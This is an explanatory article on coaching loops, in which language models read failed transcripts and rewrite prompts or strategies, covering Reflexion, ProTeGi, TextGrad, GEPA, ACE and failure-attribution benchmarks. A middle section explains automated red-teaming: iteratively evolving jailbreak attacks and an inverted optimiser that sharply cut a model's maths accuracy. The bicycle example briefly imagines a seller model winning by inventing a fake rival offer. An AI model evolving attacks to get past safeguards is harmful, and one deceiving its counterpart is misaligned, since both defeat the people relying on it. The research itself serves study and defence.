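# How language models improve prompts and strategies by analysing lost games, and how this is used in automated red-teaming

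## What a coaching loop is and where it came from

In a coaching loop, a language model repeatedly reads records of games a model has lost or tasks it has failed, works out why, and writes a better prompt or strategy for the next attempt. A prompt is the written instruction a model receives before it starts. The loop changes only text, not the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training. Researchers use these loops to improve how models play games, to tune prompts in ordinary software, and to search for weaknesses in AI systems.

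In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Khot and colleagues, 2023), models haggled over a balloon. The seller always opened at $20 and the buyer at $10. In one game the seller, an early Anthropic model called Claude Instant, answered each low offer with little more than a complaint that it was too low, named $18 as its lowest price, and then sold the balloon for $16. A second copy of Claude Instant read the dialogue and wrote three pieces of advice. The first was that the seller had talked only about price and should have said what made the balloon special. In the next game the seller brought up the latex and the craftsmanship, turned down $15, and got $17. The buyer, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no memory of the earlier game.

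A one-dollar difference in the price of one balloon is weak evidence, because models pick their words partly at random, and two games between the same pair under the same instructions can end at different prices. The procedure also had no step for discarding advice that made results worse, which a full coaching loop adds.

### The loop in five steps

1. Play. The player, which is the model whose prompt or strategy the loop is meant to improve, plays a batch of games. Software saves a transcript of each one: the full text record, including reasoning, moves, tool calls and replies where these are available.
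2. Score. A judge decides how each game went. The judge may be a program that applies the rules, another model, or a person. One complete run of the player on one game, followed by its scoring, is a rollout.
3. Diagnose. The coach, which may be the same model as the player or a different one, reads transcripts along with their scores and explains what went wrong.
4. Revise. The coach turns its explanation into a new version of the prompt or strategy. Each version in the search is a candidate.
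5. Select. The new candidate plays games of its own. If it does better than the version it came from, the loop keeps it, and otherwise drops it. The loop then returns to step 1 with whatever has survived.

Even judging the game can be difficult. In the balloon game, the price was the score, but another model had to read the dialogue and decide whether the two sides had reached a deal. Fu and colleagues found that this model was better at recognising deals than at recognising when talks had broken down.

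Diagnosis and revision often happen in a single call to the coach. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), for example, the coach receives the player's current prompt and a set of transcripts, each marked as a success or a failure. It is instructed to identify what went well and badly, diagnose how the prompt contributed, and write a complete replacement. Diagnosing the prompt's role matters because a player may lose through bad luck, or through a blunder that no instruction would have prevented. A coach that rewrites the prompt after every such loss will fill it with unnecessary instructions.

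A loop can keep one candidate at a time and replace it with a better one, or it can keep several and make new candidates from them. The second kind is an evolutionary search, which takes its terms from biology. A mutation makes a new candidate by changing an existing one, and a crossover makes one by combining two or more.

### The objective

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the problem formally. With the weights held fixed, it comes to this:

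```
π* = argmax over π of  E[ μ( Φ(x; π, θ), m ) ]     with (x, m) drawn from T
     subject to:  number of rollouts ≤ B
```

Here π is the prompt and θ the weights. Each task has two parts. The player sees x, such as an opening position or a customer's question, and the judge uses m, such as an answer key, to score the result. Φ is the whole player, including any tools around the model, and μ is the judge's score, between 0 and 1. E is the average over tasks drawn from the distribution T, and B is the budget. In the original formula, the optimiser can also change θ, so prompt search and weight training can be compared on the same terms.

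If we rescale the balloon seller's price so that $10 counts as 0 and $20 as 1, the first game scores 0.6 and the second 0.7. But the objective is the average score over every negotiation that matters to the person running the loop, including those with other buyers and perhaps other goods. A prompt that gets an extra dollar from one buyer may not help in the other negotiations. Nobody can compute this average exactly, and an unbiased estimate needs a held-out set, meaning games, tasks or opponents that neither the coach nor the selection step has seen.

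The games that test each candidate also count towards the budget, so it runs out quickly. With 1,000 rollouts and 50 test games per candidate, a loop can try at most 20 candidates. Cutting the test to 10 games would allow up to 100 candidates, but the decision to keep or drop each one would rest on much weaker evidence.

In a coaching loop, the diagnosis also has to indicate how to change the prompt. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, define the best prompt as the highest-scoring one among all coherent pieces of text. A training algorithm can calculate how a tiny change in each weight would affect the score, but a word such as "refuse" can't be changed by a tiny amount, so a search over text can't be guided by the same calculation.

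### Changing the text and changing the weights

Reinforcement learning pursues the same objective differently. It reduces each rollout to a number, the reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, describe the usual signal as a single bit per rollout, a success or a failure. The transcript of a lost negotiation includes much more information, such as where the seller gave way and which arguments the buyer ignored. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a compiler error message that identifies the fault in a piece of code, which the scoring function then reduces to a zero. They say reinforcement learning typically needs tens of thousands of rollouts to fit a new task.

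Storing lessons as text also has practical advantages. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reflexion* that nobody has to retrain the model, that written feedback can single out a particular action, and that the stored lessons stay readable. Many people can use the strongest models only through a paid interface, which lets them change the prompt but not the weights. Shinn and colleagues concede, however, that the method depends on the model's ability to evaluate its own work and has no formal guarantee of success. And if a lesson is deleted from the prompt, the model goes back to playing as it did before.

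Written feedback can be used to train a model's weights as well as to revise its prompt. Song and colleagues, for example, give a model written criticism during training and withhold it afterwards. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on feedback in words, therefore sorts methods by when the feedback takes effect. The same criticism can redirect a single attempt if the model reads it while working, or alter all later behaviour if it is used in training. A coaching loop does not quite fit this scheme, because the weights never change but the revised prompt carries the lesson into later games. Tayal and colleagues note that a model criticising itself has no way to identify information it lacks, so the loop cannot easily fill gaps in the model's knowledge.

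Blind evolutionary search also leaves the model's weights unchanged. It deletes, swaps or paraphrases phrases in a prompt, tests the result, and keeps whatever scores better, without analysing why the parent prompt lost. Pryzant and colleagues call this kind of search "directionless", and it uses many rollouts on edits unrelated to the fault. A coach can target its edits, but its explanation of a defeat can be fluent and wrong, so the loop still tests each edit and keeps what scores better. Only experiments can show whether the diagnosis helps much when both methods get the same number of tries.

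Both contrasts appear in Turing (1950), the paper that introduced the imitation game. Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, and he compared the process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation that will fix it. He also argued that when a pupil is taught only by rewards and punishments, the amount of information it receives cannot exceed the number of them applied. He imagined a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing at the text, with a blow for every wrong guess. Instructions in some language would spare the child most of the blows. Turing assumed that a human would do the coaching, and for about seventy years there was little alternative.

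### From random mutation to written diagnosis

Evolutionary computation began without a coach. Nils Aall Barricelli ran computer simulations of evolution in 1953, and in the 1960s Lawrence Fogel and John Holland in the United States, and Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in Germany, turned variation and selection into working optimisation methods. By the 1990s, John Koza and others were evolving whole computer programs. Language models that could read a failure and comment on it usefully arrived much later. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, the ProTeGi prompt optimiser, by Pryzant and colleagues, and the balloon experiment all appeared in 2023, followed later that year by OPRO, Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt. In 2024, Rainbow Teaming applied evolutionary search to attacks on language models.

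Systems from 2025 include GEPA, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, and the open-source OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* appeared in May 2026, as did *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues), which presents a search method that evolves answers instead of prompts. *NLPG* and *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* followed in September 2026.

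### Why red-teaming suits the loop

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail so that its makers can measure and fix its weaknesses. With language models, this often means jailbreaking, which Pryzant and colleagues define as a user's strategy for getting an AI to break its own rules. The system under attack is called the target. In the loop, the attacker takes the player's place and the judge decides whether the attack succeeded. A refused attack counts as a lost game, and it leaves a readable record.

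That record matters most when the attacker keeps losing. If a hundred attempts in a row fail against a well-defended target, a success-or-failure reward is zero for all of them, and a coach can't use it to tell a near miss from a hopeless try. The transcripts may show that one reply was a flat refusal, another a partial answer, and a third a misunderstanding of the request, so the coach can treat each differently.

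The formal objective carries over with little change. If the judge gives 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, the average score is the attack success rate (ASR). However, people use ASR to mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test goals on which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success and the attacker gets ten attempts at every goal, the ASR is 10% by the first definition and about 65% by the second.

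Agrawal and colleagues inverted their prompt optimiser's score so that it rewarded failure. They let the optimiser add irrelevant material to the instructions for a set of competition mathematics problems, as long as the task itself stayed intact. On 30 problems held back from the search, with five runs each, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most of its responses, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction where the answer should have been, so the search had found a weakness in how the model follows instructions rather than in its mathematics. This is a weaker test than an attack on safety training, because the target did not have to refuse anything. It does show that the same method can lower a model's performance as well as raise it, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest reusing what the search finds as stress tests and as data for safety training.

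Red-teaming least resembles a game when it comes to deciding who won. The rules settle this in chess, but in red-teaming a judge has to decide whether the target's response counts as a win for the attacker. The target may agree in a helpful tone and then supply nothing useful, or produce something that looks dangerous but is wrong. If the judge is lenient, selection will favour attacks that satisfy the judge, whether or not they would worry anyone else.

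## Diagnosing why a game was lost

In an invented game, one model sells a used bicycle to another, and the seller wins if it gets at least $180. The buyer opens at $140. The seller asks for $200 but adds that it could go as low as $160. The buyer offers $160. The seller mentions the new brakes and asks for $175. The buyer repeats its offer of $160, and the seller accepts at the sixth move.

A coach reviewing a lost negotiation could blame move 2, where the seller revealed its lowest price, or move 6, where it accepted a losing price. The coach could also write that the seller should have negotiated more firmly, but that fits nearly every lost negotiation and doesn't identify a particular move. Someone reading the transcript could defend any of these diagnoses, but each leads to a different instruction in the next prompt.

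### What the coach reads

If the coach sees only the outcome, a sale at $160, it has to guess at the cause. The transcript shows it the moves that led there. The judge may also produce text while scoring the game, such as compiler errors, a list of failed rubric items, or a judge model's reasons. Agrawal and colleagues call this text the evaluation trace, to distinguish it from the player's own output, and their optimiser passes both to the coach.

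An experiment with Reflexion shows why the judge's text matters. Shinn and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 hard programming problems in the language Rust, and it solved 60% of them at the first attempt. When it wrote tests for its programs, ran them and reflected on the failures, it solved 68%. When it reflected without any tests, it solved only 52%. Shinn and colleagues think it couldn't identify which programs already worked, and broke some of them by editing. Each gap was four problems, so the exact size means little.

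Incorrect feedback from an evaluator can also make results worse. On MBPP, a set of Python exercises, 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were incorrect. Reflexion scored 77% on MBPP, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without Reflexion.

A coach that reads only losses has trouble telling what caused them from what the player does in every game. The bicycle seller, for example, may mention the new brakes whether it wins or loses. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) gives an example from MAST, a list of 14 failure types that researchers drew from 150 transcripts: failures to check work "appear frequently even in successful runs." Pairing losses with wins helps the coach tell the difference. The method in *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps a diagnosis only if the evidence behind it separates failed runs from successful ones. However,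 the wins take up room in the coach's input, and a player that has lost every game so far has no wins to include.

The coach can study a single game in detail, but the lesson may apply only to that game. Studying a batch shows which faults recur. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined failures in multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles work on one task. It tested three methods of having a model read the logs and name the agent at fault. All three were often wrong about individual runs, but over all the logs of one system, each correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures.

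Long transcripts make diagnosis harder. In the same experiments, accuracy at naming the exact step fell to nearly zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps. Summaries are quicker to read, but whoever writes one has to decide what matters before anyone has made the diagnosis. For example, "The parties settled at $160 after two counter-offers" summarises the bicycle sale fairly but leaves out the mistake. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a benchmark called TraceElephant as evidence that full execution traces improve diagnosis. A coach can also read a long log in pieces, but this uses more tokens (the word fragments that models process). Zhang and colleagues used about 88,000 tokens per log when the model went step by step, and about 17,000 when it read everything at once.

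Finally, the coach can write its criticism freely or choose from a fixed list of failure types. A list makes it easy to count faults across hundreds of games, or to sort refusals in red-teaming. People also agree more readily on broad labels. In *CUADebug* (2026), researchers examined failed runs of agents that operate a computer, and before discussing their differences they agreed on the broad category in 94.6% of cases and on the step in 85.8%. But a label such as "poor planning" doesn't tell the player what to do differently, and a list leaves out faults its makers hadn't encountered. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) requires the model to give a reason for the failure and a better action, which is closer to a coach's job, although the benchmark relies on another model to grade the answers.

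### Three early designs

Reflexion, from 2023, works on one task at a time. After each attempt, a model reads the transcript, the judge's score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection in the first person. Software adds the reflection to the player's input for the next attempt, usually keeping only the latest one to three to save space. The cycle ends when the judge accepts an attempt or the tries run out.

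Shinn and colleagues tried this on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. The judge could be a simple rule that told the player to stop and reflect if it kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, a player built on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds, while the same player without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds. The player retried the same rooms, so a note about where an object was could be enough to win. The result doesn't show that the lessons would help in a new room.

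A retry can succeed even when the reflection that preceded it is partly wrong. In one published example, the player had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then walked to desk 2 and tried unsuccessfully to use the lamp from there. In its reflection, it attributed the failure to the order of its search and wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. On the next attempt, it went to desk 1, again took the mug first, and switched on the lamp. The reflection helped because it also mentioned that the lamp was on desk 1.

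Reflexion failed on WebShop, a simulated online store. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the player showed no sign of improvement and its reflections weren't helpful. Reflexion also didn't help StarChat-beta, a weaker model, which scored 26% on Python exercises with or without it.

ProTeGi, also from 2023, diagnoses the prompt rather than a single attempt. Pryzant and colleagues used it on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a comment was hate speech. The player runs through 64 examples, and software collects its mistakes in groups of four. For each group, the coach sees the current prompt and the mistakes, and gives four reasons why the prompt could have led to them. Pryzant and colleagues call these reasons textual gradients, after the numerical gradients used to train neural networks. Given a second instruction, a model then edits the prompt to fix each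 fault.

The coach is instructed to explain why the prompt got the examples wrong, which leaves little room to attribute a failure to a chance error by the player. This can produce poor criticisms, as two of those printed by Pryzant and colleagues show. In a jailbreak-detection task, the criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the edited prompt instead asked the player to detect the harmful subject of a single example. In a sarcasm task, the criticism was only that the prompt was not specific enough and lacked context. ProTeGi still improved on the starting prompts by an average of 15.3% across four tasks, because it generated many criticisms and kept only the prompts that scored well.

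Neither design says what to do when the player consists of several components. Suppose the bicycle seller is two models, a planner that sets the price limits and a writer that composes the messages. The writer revealed the lowest price, but perhaps the planner had passed it on without marking it as private. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, deal with this by sending criticism backwards through the system. With a single prompt, the procedure is:

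```
forward:    answer     = player(prompt, question)
            evaluation = judge(answer)

backward:   criticism of answer = coach(answer, evaluation)
            criticism of prompt = coach(prompt, answer, criticism of answer)
```

The coach first explains how the answer should change to get a better evaluation, which can come from program tests, a simulator or another model. It then uses that explanation, the prompt and the answer to explain how the prompt should change to get a better answer. In the two-model seller, it would criticise the message, then the plan behind the message, then the planner's prompt. If one plan fed several messages, the coach would collect the criticisms from all of them. With a batch of games, TextGrad joins the criticisms together. A system with *n* links between its parts needs at most *n* extra model calls per round to produce the criticisms.

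TextGrad used GPT-4o to improve prompts for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising its accuracy from 77.8% to 91.9% on an object-counting task and from 72.9% to 81.1% on school mathematics. Each prompt search used 36 training examples and kept a new prompt only if it did better on a separate validation set. An existing optimiser that added worked examples to the prompt did equally well on school mathematics.

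TextGrad is modelled on backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how much each weight in a neural network contributed to an error. But its criticisms are a model's written opinions rather than exact calculations, so if the coach misjudges the message, it will base its criticism of the plan on that mistake. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) objects to the comparison in its title. *TextualVerifier* (2025) points out that TextGrad does not check its criticisms, and adds a step in which several model outputs vote on each reasoning step. This raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4%, a small gain for about six extra model calls.

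### How often the diagnosis is right

Zhang and colleagues put this to the test with Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems had tried to answer practical questions, often by browsing the web or reading files. An algorithm had assembled most of them, and researchers had built one, Magentic-One, by hand. Each log carries a label for the agent responsible and the step at which it made its decisive error, defined as follows:

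```
D(i, t) = 1  if the run failed, but would have succeeded
             had agent i's action at step t been correct
        = 0  otherwise

label = the pair (i, t) with D(i, t) = 1 and the smallest t
```

The definition excludes mistakes that make no difference to the outcome, and a run can contain many of them. If correcting any one of several mistakes would have made the run succeed, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs and applying this definition. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases, which the group then discussed until everyone agreed.

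GPT-4o then read the same logs in three ways. The table averages its results over the two kinds of system, with and without GPT-4o being shown the correct answer to the question.

| How GPT-4o read the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step, stopping at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Choosing a half, then a half of that, and so on | 40.5% | 13.6% |
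| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The model did much better than chance at naming the agent at fault but only slightly better at naming the step. Reading the whole log at once helped it name the agent, but its choice of step was then worse than a random guess. Even so, on the Magentic-One logs, the model came within five steps of the label 43% of the time when it read this way. Showing it the task's correct answer raised step-by-step accuracy on the algorithm's systems from 15% to 26%, which is another reason to show the coach whatever the judge knows. Two reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not consistently do better.

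Later figures are somewhat better, though hard to compare. *DeFA* (2026) ran the step-by-step method on Who&When with three models, which identified the right agent in 41% to 47% of cases and the exact step in 22% to 27%. They came within three steps of the right one about 60% of the time. *DeFA* pools all 184 logs, whereas the 2025 averages give the smaller group of Magentic-One logs as much weight as the rest, so some of the difference comes from how the results are averaged.

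A larger successor, Who&When Pro, doesn't need experts to work out the cause of each failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers took successful runs, inserted one error at a known point in each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed. But an inserted error can leave traces that a natural one wouldn't, and a model can learn to spot those instead of diagnosing the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such traces in the benchmark. Models trained on its labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points, apparently by detecting where the agent's written reasoning stopped. When more reasoning about the task followed that point, they lost up to 99 points.

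Human labels also have limits. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people marked the critical error in each failed run. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. Even perfect agreement would show only that readers find the same step suspicious. Who&When defines the error by what would have happened after a correction, which readers cannot determine from a log alone.

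### Replaying the blamed move

To test whether the blamed move caused the loss, one can go back to it, change it, and let the game continue. *DoVer* (2025) does this for multi-agent systems. A model guesses which step caused the failure and writes a correction. The system then replays the run up to that step, applies the correction, and continues from there, and software compares the new result with the old one.

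One such replay is not enough, because the player might have won on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis therefore replay the original move as well, as a placebo, and score a diagnosis by the difference:

```
causal repair = success rate after the corrected move
              − success rate after the original move
```

They continue the game five times from each version.

The test for move 2 in the bicycle game would restart the conversation from the buyer's opening offer. The seller again asks for $200 but leaves out the sentence about going as low as $160, and both models play on. Suppose the seller gets $180 or more in seven of ten continuations with this change, and in one of ten when it repeats its original words. The causal repair is the difference between the two rates, 60 percentage points.

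Testing the diagnosis that move 6 lost the game means replaying from that move, with the seller refusing the $160 and holding out for $180. By now the buyer knows the seller would take $160 and has little reason to pay more. Suppose the seller wins one continuation in ten. Repeating the original acceptance always ends the game at $160, a loss, so the causal repair is 10 percentage points, which could easily be luck. The diagnosis "Negotiate more firmly" can't be tested until the coach specifies which move to change and how.

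The corrected move should differ from the original only in the supposed mistake. If the coach also added a strong new sales pitch, a win might be due to the pitch. Canale and Soulis similarly worried that the diagnosing model would put a whole plan in its correction, so they discarded any free text in the replacement action. Negotiation consists of free text, so keeping edits small is especially important there.

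Canale and Soulis used the test to compare 13 models on 62 failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office, where agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. They chose failures that the agent tended to repeat, since a better prompt might prevent these. Continuing with the agent's own action rescued only 3.5% of these runs on average. The highest-scoring model, xAI's Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points for causal repair with a single corrected action. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, and five failures were not repaired by any model.

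Results on programming tasks are much less encouraging. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent more than 15,000 times from points along 47 of its failed runs to estimate its chance of success after each step. They took the decisive step to be the one where this chance fell most. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, then read the transcripts and marked the first mistake in each.

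The models identified the decisive step, where the agent's chances dropped most, in only 7 of their 188 answers. Shen and colleagues tested 95 separate steps that the models had marked, and 64 showed no drop in the agent's chances. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also each reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator was much less likely to fault successful runs, but half of the ten steps tested from that person's labels showed no drop either. The location of the largest drop is itself an estimate, and Shen and colleagues had enough restarts to confirm it fully in only 13 of the 47 runs.

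Shen and colleagues asked judges to find the earliest mistake, whereas Canale and Soulis let a model choose any step where it could supply an action that worked. A run may have several such steps, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the step where a run first goes wrong need not be the one whose correction would save it. A coach's job is closer to Canale and Soulis's task, since its advice can be useful even if it misses the exact point where the game was lost. But the back-office failures often resulted from overlooking one fact, which is easier to correct than a mistaken idea about how a program works.

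Replaying a text negotiation is easy, because restoring the game mostly means giving both models the same conversation again, along with any private notes they had. Replay is harder when the player has changed files or used websites. Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 70 of 94 coding runs exactly. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies, as a separate problem, which reconstructed states are faithful enough to use.

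Some methods therefore ask a model to predict the result of a replay instead of running it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a model judge whether a repair would have saved the run. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns programming and mathematics tasks but relies on a model's prediction for web browsing. Predicting a replay takes fewer resources than running one, but it replaces one model's opinion with another's.

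A real replay can also support more than one explanation for a loss. In *TrajAudit* (2026), annotators corrected the step they had blamed in each of 30 coding runs and resumed the agent, but the paper cautions that this check can't prove the step was the only cause. In the bicycle game, the seller might also have won by keeping its slip at move 2 and then, at move 4, pretending that another buyer had offered $185. Correcting the slip and inventing the offer might both pass the test, but the seller's owner would want only the first lesson in the prompt.

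## Turning the diagnosis into a new prompt or strategy

Suppose a replay has confirmed that the bicycle seller lost because it revealed its lowest price. The coach now has to put that lesson somewhere the seller will use it. The loop's designer usually decides in advance where lessons go, and that choice affects how much the loop can learn, how much each game costs to run, and how easily a later revision can wipe out an earlier one.

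### What the coach can revise

The smallest change is to revise a single instruction at the top of the task, such as "Never mention a price below the one you are asking for." This adds almost nothing to the cost of running a game, but one sentence can't include all the guidance a seller needs.

If the player has several components, the coach can revise one component's prompt at a time, which makes it easier to see which change affected the score. GEPA, the optimiser built by Agrawal and colleagues, takes the components in turn. With the two-model seller, it might revise the planner's prompt in one round and the writer's in the next. But every test still runs the whole system, and the component whose turn it is may have had nothing to do with the loss.

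The coach can also keep a list of lessons and add to it after each batch of games. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called ACE that does this. The player reads the whole list every time it plays, so a long list is expensive. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, a player with ACE's list processed about 366,000 input tokens per task, compared with 169,000 for a player with GEPA's prompts. Much of that text is repeated between calls, and providers charge less for text they have already processed. In a test on OpenAI's service, this discount cut the input bill by 83%.

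A discount doesn't help the player find the right lesson in a long list. *GenericAgent* (2026) points out that models have more trouble using information in the middle of a long input than at either end, and that irrelevant text competes for their attention. Some games don't need a list. Zhang, Hu and colleagues think one reusable rule may be enough for the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers.

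Finally, the coach can write program code that plays the game, or part of it. A line of code that rejects any offer under $180 would have stopped the seller from accepting $160, whatever the buyer wrote. A prompt can't guarantee this, because the model may not follow it. But code can't easily tell whether a message gives away the seller's limit, and one bug can make it lose every game. Foundation Model Self-Play, which a later section covers, evolves game strategies as code, and some red-teaming systems evolve attacks as code.

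### Ways of changing the text

Suppose the seller's prompt reads: "You are selling a used bicycle. Be friendly. Start high and be ready to compromise." The coach could add a rule at the end: "Do not reveal your lowest price." The rest of the prompt would stay the same, including the advice to be ready to compromise, which may have caused the slip. A local edit could replace that advice with "lower your price only in return for something", or the coach could delete it.

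In a full rewrite, the coach writes the whole prompt again, so it can remove contradictions and reorganise a jumbled prompt. But any earlier lesson it fails to copy is lost.

Crossover is useful when two candidates have different strengths. If one seller hides its limit and another asks for something in return for each discount, a combined prompt might produce a seller that does both. Xu and colleagues distinguish several ways of combining two texts. A model can merge their contents, join the beginning of one to the end of the other, or replace a weaker step in one with a useful step from the other. Their search, which evolves answers instead of prompts, favours pairs whose strengths cover different parts of the problem. They don't expect every result to be better than the originals.

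Combining two good prompts can produce a worse one. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With Google's PaLM 2-L as the player, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but the combination, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", scored 49.4%. GEPA's merge step, described in the next section, avoids blending sentences by taking each component's prompt whole from one candidate or another.

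### An example of evolved text

Agrawal and colleagues published the prompts that GEPA started and ended with. One set is for a system that answers HotpotQA questions, which require information from more than one Wikipedia article. The system searches with the original question, summarises the results, writes a second search query, summarises the new results, and answers. The four steps after the first search each have their own prompt.

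The starting prompt for the second query was a one-line instruction to produce a query from the question and the first summary. It did not include the fact that a search had already taken place. After each attempt, the judge's feedback listed the relevant articles that the system had still not found.

The evolved prompt is more than a page long. It first explains that the component runs after a search on the original question, so paraphrasing that question will not help. It then describes a pattern in the failures. The first search tends to find an article about one thing in the question, while the missing article is often about something broader or connected that the summary mentions in passing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the surrounding region, the model should search for the region. The same applies when the summary describes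 a song and the question asks about the album. The prompt ends with instructions on the form of the query.

With GPT-4.1 Mini as the player, accuracy on 300 test questions rose from 38% to 69%. This gain is for the whole system, in which GEPA had also rewritten the prompts for the first summary and the final answer. The second summary still used its original prompt. The paper doesn't report accuracy with only the new search prompt.

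### Revising from scores alone

Several methods from 2023 revise prompts without reading any failures. In OPRO, by Yang and colleagues, the model that writes new prompts sees the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, and three sample problems with their correct answers. It has to write a new instruction that scores higher. It makes eight attempts per round, and software tests them and updates the list. Yang and colleagues also mention choosing sample problems that earlier instructions had failed on, but even then the model doesn't see what the player did wrong.

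On GSM8K, OPRO began with "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on a small sample of training problems. By the sixth round it had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%. Its best instruction, found in round 107, was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." It scored 80.2% on the test set, about eight points more than the well-known human-written instruction "Let's think step by step". Another Google model, text-bison, gained only about three points over the best human-written instruction.

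These phrases contain almost nothing about arithmetic. They seem to work by getting the player to reason before it answers. PaLM 2-L needed that push, since it scored 34% with no instruction. Newer models usually reason through such problems without being told to, so they have less to gain from these phrases. OPRO could hardly have discovered from a list of scores that a search component was repeating an earlier search.

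EvoPrompt keeps a population of prompts and uses a language model to mutate and recombine them. Promptbreeder also evolves the instructions for making mutations, so the search can improve how it changes prompts.

Later optimisers have largely replaced these three. MIPROv2 (2024) proposes instructions and worked examples for each component, then uses a statistical model of past scores to decide which combinations to try. TextGrad and GEPA use a language model to analyse failures. Xu and colleagues use OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve as baselines for evolving programs.

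Agrawal and colleagues compared several of these optimisers on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini. MIPROv2 left accuracy at 38% when it could change only the instructions, and raised it to 58% when it could also add worked examples. TextGrad reached 62% and GEPA 69%. But the instruction-only version of MIPROv2 beat TextGrad, 91.9 to 85.7, on PUPA, a task that involves removing private details from a user's request before an outside model sees it. The optimisers differ in much more than whether they read failures, so the comparison doesn't show how much reading failures contributes.

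### How rewriting erases earlier lessons

When a coach rewrites a long list of lessons, it has to reproduce everything worth keeping as well as add what is new, but models tend to summarise instead. The next rewrite starts from that summary, so a lost detail comes back only if the player makes the same mistake again.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues recorded an extreme case in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which a model rewrites its own notes after each task. At step 60 on AppWorld, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the player scored without notes. The researchers call this context collapse. This single case study doesn't show how often it happens.

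ACE avoids the problem by never asking a model to reproduce the whole list. It has three roles, all of which can go to the same model. The generator is the player. The reflector reads its transcripts and works out what helped or went wrong. The curator turns those conclusions into short entries, and ordinary software adds them to the list. An entry for the bicycle seller might look like this:

```
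id: price-07     helpful: 6     harmful: 1
Do not state or hint at your lowest price, even while making a counter-offer.
```

The counters record how often the player found each entry useful or misleading. Software periodically compares the entries by meaning and removes near-duplicates.

On AppWorld's standard test tasks, ACE scored 70.3 with these small updates and 56.9 without them, averaged over two measures of success. The player alone scored 53.3, so most of the gain depended on how ACE stored its lessons. The separate reflector mattered less. In a test that included harder tasks, a version of ACE that went through the training tasks only once scored 56.8 with the reflector and 55.1 without it.

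ACE has no step that tests an update before keeping it, and this makes it much cheaper than GEPA. GEPA spent about two-thirds of its input tokens on AppWorld testing candidates, and ACE used 81% fewer input tokens overall. (The paper's two counts of rollouts disagree, one giving ACE 75% fewer than GEPA and the other 43% more, so tokens are the safer comparison.)

The saving comes with a risk, because a wrong diagnosis goes straight into the list. To measure the damage, Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the reflector write deliberately harmful lessons while ACE learned to label terms in financial documents. When one in five updates was harmful, accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% without sabotage and 70.7% without ACE. ACE did worse than no list only when every update was harmful, with an accuracy of 66.7%. So the list can still help despite a fair number of bad lessons, at least when the reflector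 can check the player's work against correct answers, as it could here. When ACE worked through the test documents one by one without the answers, its accuracy was 67.3%, also below the player's score without ACE.

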